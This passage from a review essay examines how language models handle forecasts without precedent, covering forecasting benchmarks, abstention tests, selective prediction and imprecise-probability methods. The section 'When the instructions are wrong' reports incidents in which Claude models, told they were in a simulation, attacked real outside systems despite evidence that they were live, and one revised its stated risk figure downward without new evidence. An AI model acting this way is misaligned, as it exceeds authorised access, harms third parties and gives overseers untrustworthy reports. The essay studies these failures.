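| Low | 100 every season | 80% | 162 |
| High | 1,000 every season | 100% | 72 |
| Erratic | 1,000 in nineteen seasons, 1,000,000 in one mild season | 100% | 5,067 |

The high forecaster does worse than the low one in sixteen seasons out of twenty but has the better average score. If a researcher kept only the mild seasons, the low forecaster would look better. The COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation tests have this weakness, since they contain only cases in which the growth ended. A model that sensibly allowed for further growth would look bad on all three. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how often models fail in practice because they chose cases this way.

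Hedging can't explain the measles result, because that sample includes the severe seasons in which a well-judged hedge improves the score. At 16 weeks, the models' forecasts were mostly too low. On average, only 21% of outcomes fell below the forecasts' 90th percentile, when 90% should have. The more capable models had wider ranges and came closer to 90%, but their average scores were worse.

Three models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast) fit the pattern of an erratic forecaster. They had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, compared with about 400 for three versions of Mistral Large. To produce errors that large, they must have forecast enormous numbers of cases in at least some seasons.

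Another check in the study supports this reading. Merrill and colleagues converted the measles forecasts into answers to yes-or-no questions about whether cases would pass a given level. The nine levels ranged from one that 90% of outcomes passed to one that 10% passed. More capable models had better Brier scores at every level. Since the CRPS covers every possible level, the more capable models must have lost their advantage at levels higher than these.

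Merrill and colleagues conclude that a benchmark of yes-or-no questions can miss a serious failure. They are right, and the same thing happened in Freeciv, where one set of forecasts gave a correlation of +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under the CRPS. But the result also weakens the claim in their subtitle that more capable models "make worse forecasts when it matters most". A hospital deciding whether to open another ward needs to know whether cases will pass a realistic level, and the more capable models were better at predicting that.

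The models that made the runaway forecasts still failed to recognize the limits of a trend. A forecaster who had noticed that the growth couldn't continue would not give a 10% chance to there being more cases than people. But this failure seems limited to some models in some seasons, rather than part of a general tendency for forecasters to get worse at noticing change as they become more capable.

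### Naming the crisis and extrapolating anyway

When Merrill and colleagues added the hint that "the current trend may or may not continue", the correlation changed little for COVID-19 (−0.60) or hyperinflation (−0.50), but weakened to −0.26 for house prices. Telling the models what the numbers represented had more varied effects. When the prompt gave the country and start date of a COVID-19 series, the correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39. It rose by 0.86 for house prices, 0.36 for measles and 0.24 for the simulated epidemics, and did not change for hyperinflation.

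These figures are weak evidence that a hint made the models notice anything. The correlation compares models with one another, so a hint that halved every model's error would leave the correlation unchanged. A model that knows it is looking at Italy's COVID-19 cases from early 2020 may also remember what happened next, just as it may remember American house prices after 2005.

A vaguer hint in the measles test avoids the problem of memory. It identified the series only as a communicable disease in a population, without giving the disease, place or year. With this hint, the correlation moved from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks and from −0.45 to −0.27 at 16 weeks. This is the best sign in the study that capable models can use general knowledge about how a trend ends. They didn't apply that knowledge to the unlabelled numbers, understandably, since a list of rising numbers could represent almost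 anything.

The hyperinflation results are harder to excuse, because the models could identify nearly all of the crises. Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening to the country's economy during each of the 12 episodes. The models correctly described the crisis in 46 of 48 answers, and even GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest, got all 12 right. Both misses concerned Indonesia from 1993 to 1997, where the models described the boom that preceded the currency's collapse.

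However, knowing that a country had hyperinflation is different from expecting it to end. The soaring prices are the trend, so recognizing them could just as well lead a model to extrapolate. More relevant questions would have been how long hyperinflations last and what stops them.

One forecast by Claude Opus 4.6 provides more direct evidence. While forecasting prices in Brazil's hyperinflation of 1985 to 1989, the model wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform), adding downside uncertainty". It continued, "But following the trend...", and gave a median about seven million times higher than the eventual outcome. Claude mentioned that the reference class might fail, but a user who took only the numbers would have missed that warning.

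Merrill and colleagues say that Claude recalled the alternative, weighed it and discarded it. The median can't establish that Claude discarded it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a price index will reach a million and a 40% chance that a currency reform will hold it at a thousand. The correct median is a million, which will be a thousand times too high if the reform happens. Only the lower percentiles, such as the 10th and 25th, would show that the forecaster took the reform seriously, because both would be a thousand. A single answer also can't show how often models mention a break and then extrapolate.

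Claude produced this forecast without extended reasoning, and nearly all the models in the numerical-series experiments ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. The available evidence suggests that more reasoning would not have helped. Among the 11 models that reasoned normally in the Freeciv test, the correlation at the longest range was −0.56, though with so few models this could be chance. Merrill and colleagues also gave three of the most capable models more reasoning on 300 measles series. This improved GPT-5.1's forecasts at 8 and 12 weeks, but changed the three models' scores only slightly at 16 and 20 weeks. None of the three had runaway averages, so the check doesn't show whether more reasoning would have prevented them.

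Claude Opus 4.6 was also the most capable model in the study. No one appears to have published a repeat with newer models, and AI forecasting has improved a great deal since.

### The record on ordinary questions

ForecastBench is a live test, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the trend in AI scores and estimated that AI systems would match superforecasters in November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

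Other contests give similar results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance, after winning by about 20 points a year earlier. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August 2026. De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents.

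The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with superforecasters. The human forecasts date from 2024, so it has to adjust statistically for differences between the questions that people and current systems answered. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with human performance at a single point in the past.

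Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and these matter more here because the institute says they often require judgment about novel, one-off events. But forecasters on the main leaderboard also see the market's probability from ten days before the deadline. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 entries, found that 442 did significantly worse than they would have by repeating that probability. None did clearly better after correcting for the number of entries tested.

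ForecastBench's own baseline models, which have no search tools, scored 51.5 without the market's forecast and 68.1 with it, on an index where answering 50% every time scores 50. Repeating the market's forecast would have scored 70.9. That forecast reflects what other people think about the particular event, so a model can do well on an unprecedented question by staying close to it, without noticing that the question has no precedent.

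Performance also depends on the type of question. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 25 questions in each of six subjects. The models answered 84% to 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly, but 40% to 56% of the financial ones. With 25 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so only large differences like this one are meaningful.

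Adding recent news had mixed effects. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy in finance from 40% to 68%, but lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in entertainment from 68% to 40%. One error that Karkar and Chopra describe came from choosing the wrong reference class. A model was asked whether applications for MATS would open in March. At first it correctly treated MATS as an academic programme that had opened applications in March before. Given news about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, it switched to the trade show's timetable and answered no.

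Forecasts of AI progress complicate the lesson from Merrill and colleagues' work on epidemics. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that both have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, that year. AI has since solved one. The repeated underestimates are stronger evidence of a problem than this one surprise.

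In the epidemics, models extrapolated growth that was about to end, while forecasters of AI progress expected too little growth. A general rule to trust trends less therefore can't fix both errors. A model would have to recognize which kind of growth it is forecasting.

### Tests that accept only a number

These tests would be more informative if they offered the answer "no good basis for a probability", but most don't. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from the US prediction market Kalshi. The prompt requires a "yes" or "no" answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 that the answer is "yes". It also includes instructions to consider base rates and to be right about 70% of the time on "similar questions" when 70% confident. The prompt therefore assumes that every question has a reference class.

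Nel tested five models on 300 questions that closed in October and November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227. The other four scored between 0.339 and 0.433, so they would have done better by answering 50% every time. Nel concludes that all five were overconfident and that GPT-5.2, which reasoned at the greatest length, was the worst calibrated.

The result for GPT-5.2 is doubtful. When it was more than 90% confident, it was wrong 28% of the time according to one of Nel's tables and 66% according to another. Most likely, GPT-5.2 often reported its confidence in whichever answer it had given. If it answered "no" with 95% confidence, the scoring would treat this as a 95% chance of "yes". It gave a number below 50 only once in 300 questions, although the correct answer turned out to be "no" for 60% of them. Claude did so 177 times, so it probably understood the instruction as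 Nel intended. An error rate of 28% is still far too high for a model that is more than 90% confident, but the comparison between GPT-5.2 and Claude is weak evidence about reasoning.

Karkar and Chopra's calibration figures probably have the same flaw. Their prompt asks for YES or NO and a confidence between 0 and 1, which they score as the probability of YES. They report that GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitical questions right with a Brier score of 0.40. If its confidence values were probabilities of YES that agreed with its answers, the Brier score could not exceed 0.34, because each right answer would score at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1. Their examples include one NO with a confidence of 0.34 and another with 0.85, which suggests that the models did not all apply the instruction the same way. The accuracy figures don't depend on the confidence values.

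Both studies asked for a single number, and its meaning was unclear even on ordinary questions. Using it to detect that a model considered a question unlike any other would be even harder, because the model could only answer something like 50%, as it would for a fair coin. ForecastBench also records missing forecasts as 50%, and it excludes entries that omit more than 5% of forecasts from its leaderboard.

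Merrill and colleagues' percentiles leave more room, since a model can at least make its range very wide. But they count an answer without percentiles as a failure, and they exclude a model from a test if it fails on more than a fifth of the series. The weak models that they lost this way had mostly written about statistical methods instead of giving a forecast. A capable model that explained why no forecast was justified would have received the same treatment. (Some other experiments do accept "cannot be determined" as an answer.)

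Researchers could learn more from the existing format by marking in advance which questions have close precedents. If a model recognizes when close precedents are missing, its probabilities should be less extreme on those questions. Researchers would have to hide the market's probability from the model, because otherwise the model could copy it.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add percentile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026, along with a new round of superforecasts. The percentile questions should reveal runaway forecasts like those for measles, and the new human forecasts would show whether superforecasters make them too. The percentiles still describe a single probability distribution, though, so a model will have to make one up even if it judges that none is well founded.

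## Whether models decline to answer when they should

Forecasting tests mostly count a refusal to give a number as a failure. Abstention tests include questions a model should not answer and measure how often it declines.

### Six kinds of question

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that they should decline to answer and many ordinary ones. It sorted the questions into six kinds, illustrated here with invented examples.

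| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Unknown answer | Who will be the first person born on Mars? |
| Outdated information | Who holds the marathon world record? |
| False premise | Why did Keynes design the Eiffel Tower? |
| Subjective | Is jazz better than opera? |
| Missing context | The bus goes at 30 km an hour. How long does the trip take? |
| Unclear intent | What number do I call in an emergency? (with no country given) |

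An answer counted as an abstention if the model said it didn't know, expressed real doubt, asked for clarification or pointed out a false assumption. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the answers and matched human labels on about 88% of a hand-labelled sample. The main score was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. When models abstained, they were usually right to do so.

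Recall ranged from almost 100% on one set of questions that nobody can answer to almost zero on medical questions from which the researchers removed all information about the patient. Model size made hardly any difference. On average, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

The models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The differences between kinds of question and between training methods may be a better guide.

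### Unknown answers and outdated ones

Models did best on questions with unknown answers, including those about future events and unsolved problems. This is encouraging for the question about a Martian town's independence, since a model that abstained would at least not state the outcome as a fact.

But a model should also decline to say how tomorrow's coin toss will land, even though 50% is a sound probability for heads. The test gives the same credit for abstaining on the coin toss and on the Martian town. A high score shows that a model recognizes when nobody knows the answer, but not whether it can tell a well-founded probability from a baseless one. The questions are also public, and Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been in the models' training data.

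*PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist, so there is no need to check whether anyone knows the answers. Models behaved much as they did when asked about rare but real concepts. They may therefore have trouble telling what nobody knows, like the answer to the Mars question, from what few people know, like the small town's population.

Questions whose answers have changed are closer to the case of the rerouted bus. To find them, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October and December 2024 versions of FreshQA, a regularly updated set of questions about current affairs. They expected models to abstain if the answer had changed between the two versions, after the models' training data ended. Models that were better at answering the other questions tended to abstain less on these, possibly because they had learned more of the old answers.

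This is difficult to score because nothing in a question shows whether its answer changed during those seven weeks. Suppose a test asks who holds each of 100 offices, and five of those offices get new holders. A model that warns every time that its information may be out of date behaves sensibly, but 95 of its 100 warnings will look unnecessary. A better test would check whether a model warns more often for facts that change quickly than for those that rarely change.

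A model's test scores can go out of date too. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) sorted benchmark questions by the date of their source material. On newer material, GPT-5.6 did worse at predicting citations between scientific papers but better at answering questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020. Most of this material probably existed when OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, so outdated knowledge can't fully explain these differences.

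In a study of 19 open models and 12 datasets, the latest year's accuracy predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did. The study did not measure abstention, but if a confidence threshold is set using old questions, the error rate can be expected to drift in the same way.

### More reasoning, less abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two ordinary models with versions of them trained to reason at length. The reasoning versions were better at solving problems but abstained on unanswerable ones 24% less on average, often making up the missing information. Allowing one of them up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512 improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

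Another comparison tested a single model at successive stages of its training. Training on example answers and human preferences made the model abstain more often on most kinds of unanswerable question, but less often on questions with missing context. A final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, then made it abstain less often.

The reasoning models often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. A system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more, with little loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes what they see as an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. But a short prompt can't teach a model much, so some of the failures to abstain must come from how the model interprets its task.

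Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, examined whether models that fail to abstain can nonetheless recognize that a problem is unanswerable. They gave five open reasoning models mathematics problems that were impossible to solve, for instance because a key fact was missing, and instructed the models to answer "I don't know" in such cases.

The worst-performing model, a Llama-based version of DeepSeek-R1, abstained on 17% of the problems. It made up an answer to 28% and was still reasoning when it reached the length limit on the other 55%. In one made-up answer, a model added a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem.

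The researchers then interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases that would have run out of space, the model could give a correct "I don't know". This is suggestive, but the repeated interruptions gave each model several chances to say it. The researchers also asked the models to explain why a problem was unanswerable. Many did so correctly, though they could tell from the request that something was wrong with the problem.

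Better evidence came from a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether the model is working on a solvable problem. The probe was trained on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and was above 80% by the end for most of the models. By then a model may already have written that something was missing, so the probe may partly have detected doubts the model had written down.

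When the probe indicated that a problem was probably unsolvable, Liu and colleagues inserted a note that information might be missing and an instruction not to make assumptions. They also let the model stop reasoning early. Here are the results on 284 unsolvable and 284 solvable problems.

| Model | Abstained before | Abstained after | Solvable problems right before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
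| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

The probe was a better trigger for the instruction than the model's own words. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, inserting the instruction whenever an interim answer was "I don't know" raised abstention to only 42%, compared with 74% when the probe triggered it. Much of the effect came from the instruction, since stopping early without it resulted in only 44% abstention.

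In these problems, the models often detected that something was missing but neither acted on it nor reported it. It isn't clear that they would also detect a missing reference class. Anyone working through a problem will run into the gap left by a deleted number, but last year's bus records give a definite answer even when the route has changed.

### When a threshold meets unfamiliar questions

In selective prediction, a model abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold, which developers usually have to choose using familiar questions. Kamath, Jia and Liang studied this problem for question answering in 2020. They found that a model's confidence became unreliable on questions from a new domain, according to Zheng, Li and colleagues in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift* (2026).

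Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test on financial text. They trained a language model with half a billion parameters to pick out the names of people, organizations and places in US company filings. They then tested it on about 300 sentences each from other filings, financial news and tweets about general topics.

| Text | Sentences with an error | Error rate after abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Company filings | 34% | Below 2% when answering 40% of sentences |
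| Financial news | 59% | About 15% to 25% when answering few sentences |
| General tweets | About 95% | No usefully large group with a low error rate |

Abstention worked very well on familiar text, helped on news and failed on tweets. The confidence scores only partly explain the failure on tweets. If 95 of 100 sentences contain an error, even perfect selection could keep only five. A warning that the whole batch is unfamiliar would help a user more, and Zheng and colleagues recommend checking for a severe shift before applying any threshold.

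The best confidence score also depended on the text. For filings, it was the probability that the model gave to its whole output, which was higher for a correct name than for an incorrect one about 84% of the time. For tweets, this fell to 63%. The probability of the name alone fell less, from 80% to 72%. The model wrote its answers in a fixed format, and most of the output was punctuation and labels that it could predict with near certainty whatever the text was about.

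Another score measured how often the model gave the same answer in five attempts. On news and tweets, the answers with the most agreement were less reliable than some with less agreement, so trusting only unanimous answers would have worked particularly badly.

Recalibrating the scores would not solve this problem. The usual methods rescale confidence but rarely change which answers rank above others (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*).

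### A guaranteed error rate

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, try to guarantee the error rate among the answers that a model gives. Their models choose from a list of options, such as the possible topics of a customer's message. A separate formula estimates the risk of each answer from the model's probabilities and a few other signals. The researchers then choose the threshold as follows:

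1. Arrange the candidate thresholds from strictest to most lenient.
2. For each one, use answers set aside for this purpose to calculate an upper bound on the error rate, with 90% confidence.
3. Stop at the first threshold whose bound is above the target, and use the last one that passed.

For a 10% target, a threshold could pass with as few as 22 answers if all were correct. A 5% target would take at least 45.

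The method guarantees at least a 90% chance that the chosen threshold keeps the error rate within the target. This guarantee assumes, as conformal prediction does, that the new questions are exchangeable with the set-aside ones. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for an unseen shift, so they measured how often the method missed the target.

Each model was trained three times and tested on nine kinds of shifted data, making 27 tests per model. With a 10% target, the full method answered 33% of the questions and exceeded the target in 4 tests when used with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it answered 60% and exceeded the target in 6 tests. It never exceeded a 5% target, but only because it abstained on nearly every question.

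The method also measures how far each input is from familiar data and can apply a stricter threshold to distant inputs, but this had little effect. Distance alone was barely better than chance at predicting errors, because some unfamiliar inputs were easy and models were confidently wrong about other inputs that looked familiar, such as the rerouted bus.

Another test removed the correct option from the list, which put the models in the same position as Ngo's forecaster, whose list of sciences didn't include computer science. The full method abstained on about 40% of these questions with either model. But the larger model's rate was 72%, 14% and 38% in its three training runs, which is too inconsistent to rely on.

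### Does grading teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models, like students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, score higher by guessing than by abstaining. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.2 points on average, while abstaining is worth nothing. Developers who optimize models for such benchmarks will get models that guess.

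The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that people who rate answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, so training on their ratings can reward a confident fabrication more than an admission of ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing benchmarks are scored, because adding a few tests of hallucination would leave most of the incentive to guess in place. One way to do this is to subtract points for mistakes, which sets a confidence threshold as Chow's rule does. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and declining scores zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

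Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstain less after training on checkable answers, which fits this account. Overconfident forecasts fit it less directly, because the Brier score already penalizes misplaced confidence. A model that gives a probability of 90% without good reason is not exploiting that score, and may have picked up the habit from other training. Even a well-designed penalty, like the Brier score, scores the coin and the Martian town the same.

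Developers also may not be able to choose how cautious a model will be just by adjusting the reward for abstaining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, studied TruthRL, a method that gives a model one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and minus one for a mistake. When they retrained models with different rewards for abstaining, the answer rate hardly changed. This result doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, whose argument concerns the grading that shapes models in general.

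Zhang and colleagues also asked what such training improves. Suppose a model that would get 40 of 100 questions wrong abstains on 30, including 24 of those 40. It then makes 16 mistakes in 70 answers, an error rate of 23%. If training also corrects five of those mistakes, the error rate falls to 16%, although the model is no better at abstaining when it should.

TruthRL helped mostly by making models better at answering. On average, 84% of the questions its models declined to answer were ones the original model had got wrong. Declining whenever a confidence score fell below a threshold did just as well without any training, if the score was based on how much repeated answers varied in meaning. When the score was based on the original model's token probabilities, the figure was only 59%.

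Models can learn to judge their own limits better when they are rewarded directly for doing so. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, asked small open models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger model. Without training, the models took on too many problems. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions improved their judgment considerably without reducing their ability to solve problems. Some of the improvement carried over to new datasets.

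The overall rate of abstention is a poor measure of whether a model abstains on the right problems. In one comparison, a model trained on a stronger model's explanations attempted 82.4% of the mathematics problems, almost exactly the 81.8% it could solve. Yet only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to attempt a problem were right, fewer than if it had attempted them all. After reinforcement learning, the same base model made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

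To provide this reward, the researchers let each model attempt every problem five times and checked the results. Nobody can do that for questions like those about a Martian town, so someone would have to label them in advance as deserving an abstention. People who disagree about whether one-off events can have probabilities would disagree about the labels.

### When the instructions are wrong

A model carrying out a task may have to recognize that its instructions no longer describe its situation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

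Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such evidence only about 1% of the time. Investigators then showed the evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time and without the history of the task, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems.

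That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the investigators asked the copies directly whether each piece of evidence was real, while the original model had to raise the question itself. It didn't raise the question for 27% of the evidence, but it attributed another 72% to the simulation, so not raising the question explains only part of the failure.

Claude had some reason to doubt that it was on the real internet, since security tests are normally simulations. If one test in 1,000 were connected to the internet by mistake, a clue 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation would raise the probability of a real connection to only 9%. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise it to 91%. Claude saw many clues over a long session. Even a 9% chance of harming a real company would have been a good reason to stop and ask.

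The investigators also reran parts of the session with clearer signs that the system was real. At one decision point, Claude acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of these reruns, up from about 11%, but it still continued in about 45% of them, as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live reliably stopped it from taking the original route.

Its stated probabilities were not much help either. Claude first put the chance that the target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, or less. It had received no new evidence about the target, but the question had made the higher figure awkward.

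The other models failed in different ways. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that they were a copy of the internet. It stopped when it realized its mistake, but it usually continued when investigators reran the episode. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 would have passed a test that only checked whether it had noticed that the connection was real.

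In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The result is a reason to worry about how they would act if they were wrong, but it doesn't measure how often they would recognize a real connection.

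The four incidents cannot provide that rate either. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs with serious failures, all from tests built by the same partner. The rate should be calculated over only the runs in which a model was told that it was in a simulation while it had access to real systems, because most of the 481 million transcripts contained no such mistake for the model to notice. Seven failures would be 70% of ten such runs but only 1% of 700. A model that noticed the mistake and stopped before doing any damage would not have caused an incident for Anthropic to find.

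## Experiments that ask models for a range, or let them say no answer can be given

A model that declines to answer doesn't show whether the outcome is random, like a coin toss, or has no precedent, like the first town on Mars. Several studies from 2026 let models express this difference, either by giving a range of probabilities or by choosing an option such as "cannot be determined".

### Four ways to ask

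In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) tested four prompts that each ask about every possible answer on a list.

| Method | What the model gives for each answer | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Betting price | The most it would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the answer is correct | Prices add up to $1 |
| Probability range | The lowest probability it finds plausible and the highest it would defend | The lowest figures add up to no more than 1 |
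| Credal set | One probability from each of several models, or from each of several runs of one model | Each set adds up to no more than 1 |
| Possibility score | A rating from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully plausible), with a separate rating for "some other answer" | None |

Betting prices amount to a single probability distribution, so they measure first-order uncertainty. The other three methods are meant to measure second-order uncertainty. For a single answer, this is the width of its range. For a whole list, it is the largest gap between the highest and lowest probability of any statement about the answer, such as "it is A or B". That gap is slow to compute for a long list, so Yang and colleagues use an upper bound on it:

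$$\text{imprecision} \le 1 - \sum_y \underline{p}(y),$$

where $\underline{p}(y)$ is the lowest probability given to answer $y$. Here is how the bound works for a four-sided die.

| What the model knows | Range for each face | Sum of lowest figures | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die is fair | Exactly 25% | 1 | 0 |
| The die is loaded, but not heavily | 10% to 40% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The die could be loaded in any way | 0% to 100% | 0 | 1 |

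In the middle row, the chance of rolling a one or a two could be anything from 20% to 80%, a gap of 0.6. A model limited to one number per face would answer 25% in all three rows.

The bound can also be positive when nothing is vague. If a model lists only three of four faces and gives each exactly 25%, the lowest figures add up to 0.75 and the bound is 0.25. Possibility scores handle forgotten answers better because the model rates "some other answer" separately. But their measure of imprecision is the second-highest rating divided by the highest. Both sides of a fair coin are fully plausible, so the coin gets a 1, the same as for someone with no idea.

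### A letter puzzle with a fixed rule

To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini examples of a hidden rule for changing strings of letters. The rule moved every letter 13 places along the alphabet and then brought the last letter to the front, so APPLE became RNCCY. Each letter then had a fixed chance of becoming lower case. More examples make the rule easier to work out, but they don't help predict which letters will be lower case.

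The researchers first gave the model 80 examples and raised the chance of lower case from 0 to 50%. The model's betting prices and its ordinary stated confidence both showed more uncertainty as the noise increased. Its probability ranges and credal sets hardly changed, which is correct because uncertainty about the rule itself stayed the same. Its possibility scores changed somewhat.

Yang and colleagues then held the noise at 25% and varied the number of examples. With more examples, the model's error rate fell and its probability ranges narrowed at about the same pace. Its ordinary confidence stayed low, which they count as a failure, though it may not be one. The scoring ignored whether letters were upper or lower case. If the model treated case as part of the answer, low confidence was reasonable, because even someone who knows the rule perfectly has only a 32% chance of getting every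 letter's case right in a four-letter string.

This is good evidence that a model can state two kinds of uncertainty separately, but weaker evidence that it judges how well the examples apply. The rule never changed, so a model that narrowed its range only because the prompt was longer would have done just as well. Switching the rule from 13 places to 5 after the fortieth example would distinguish the two, because a model that judges whether the examples apply should widen its range again when the old ones stop working.

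### Questions that somebody can answer

The study's other tasks don't involve a regime change either. Yang and colleagues drew 200 exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and 200 general-knowledge questions from each of two others, MAQA and AmbigQA. They checked whether GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more uncertain about the answers they got wrong.

The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It covers only questions with one correct answer.

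| Questions | GPT-5, one number | GPT-5, range | Gemini, one number | Gemini, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.862 | 0.733 | 0.786 |
| MAQA | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.689 | 0.730 |
| AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.669 | 0.713 |

Asking for a range made almost no difference for GPT-5 and helped Gemini a little. Credal sets built from five runs worked best for GPT-5 on all three sets of questions, but for Gemini on AmbigQA they did worse (0.598) than a single number.

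The study also compared each model's chosen answer with its probability ranges. The model usually chose the answer with the highest lower probability, as the maxmin rule recommends. This doesn't show that the models follow the rule, because a model may choose an answer first and then give it a high lower probability.

A lookup would settle all these questions, as it would the one about the small town's population. A model could do very well on this test and still not recognize a question that nobody has the evidence to answer.

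### Ranges built from several versions of a model

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, calculate a range without asking the model for one. They train several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a fixed language model. Each adapter is trained with different settings and on a different random sample of the same data. The range for an answer runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any adapter gives it.

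The usual practice is to average the adapters' outputs, which hides any differences between them. Five outputs of 50% have the same average as outputs of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

The system returns a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every other answer, so nobody has to choose a confidence threshold. If answer A has a range of 55% to 70% and B has 20% to 35%, the system returns A. If the ranges are 45% to 70% and 25% to 50%, they overlap, so it returns both.

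Manchingal and colleagues tested this with three models of seven to nine billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a single answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. When the researchers corrupted the text that accompanied the questions, the share of questions that received a single answer fell from 87–92% to 65–71%.

This comes closer to a failed reference class than the letter puzzle does, because the ranges changed when the evidence became unreliable. The systems still committed to an answer about two times in three, which isn't always a mistake, since a model may know the answer without the text.

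Out-of-date evidence is harder to notice than corrupted evidence. Last year's records for the 8:15 bus contain no errors, so adapters trained on them could all agree on 50% the day before the route changes. The width of the range depends on how much the adapters' training differed, and they all learned from the same records.

### Letting a model answer "cannot be determined"

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, lets models reject a question altogether. The study starts from a theory about how much evidence to consider. Each extra clue provides information about the question, but it also commits the reasoner to a view of how reliable their own assumptions are, and the theory treats this commitment as a penalty. If that reliability is uncertain enough, the penalty outweighs the benefit after a few clues. Bogdan therefore predicts that longer reasoning will make language models worse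 at questions involving deep uncertainty, but not at ordinary ones.

The study's benchmark, FEH-79, has 79 questions in four categories. The experiment used the 31 that a program could score.

| Category | Example | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
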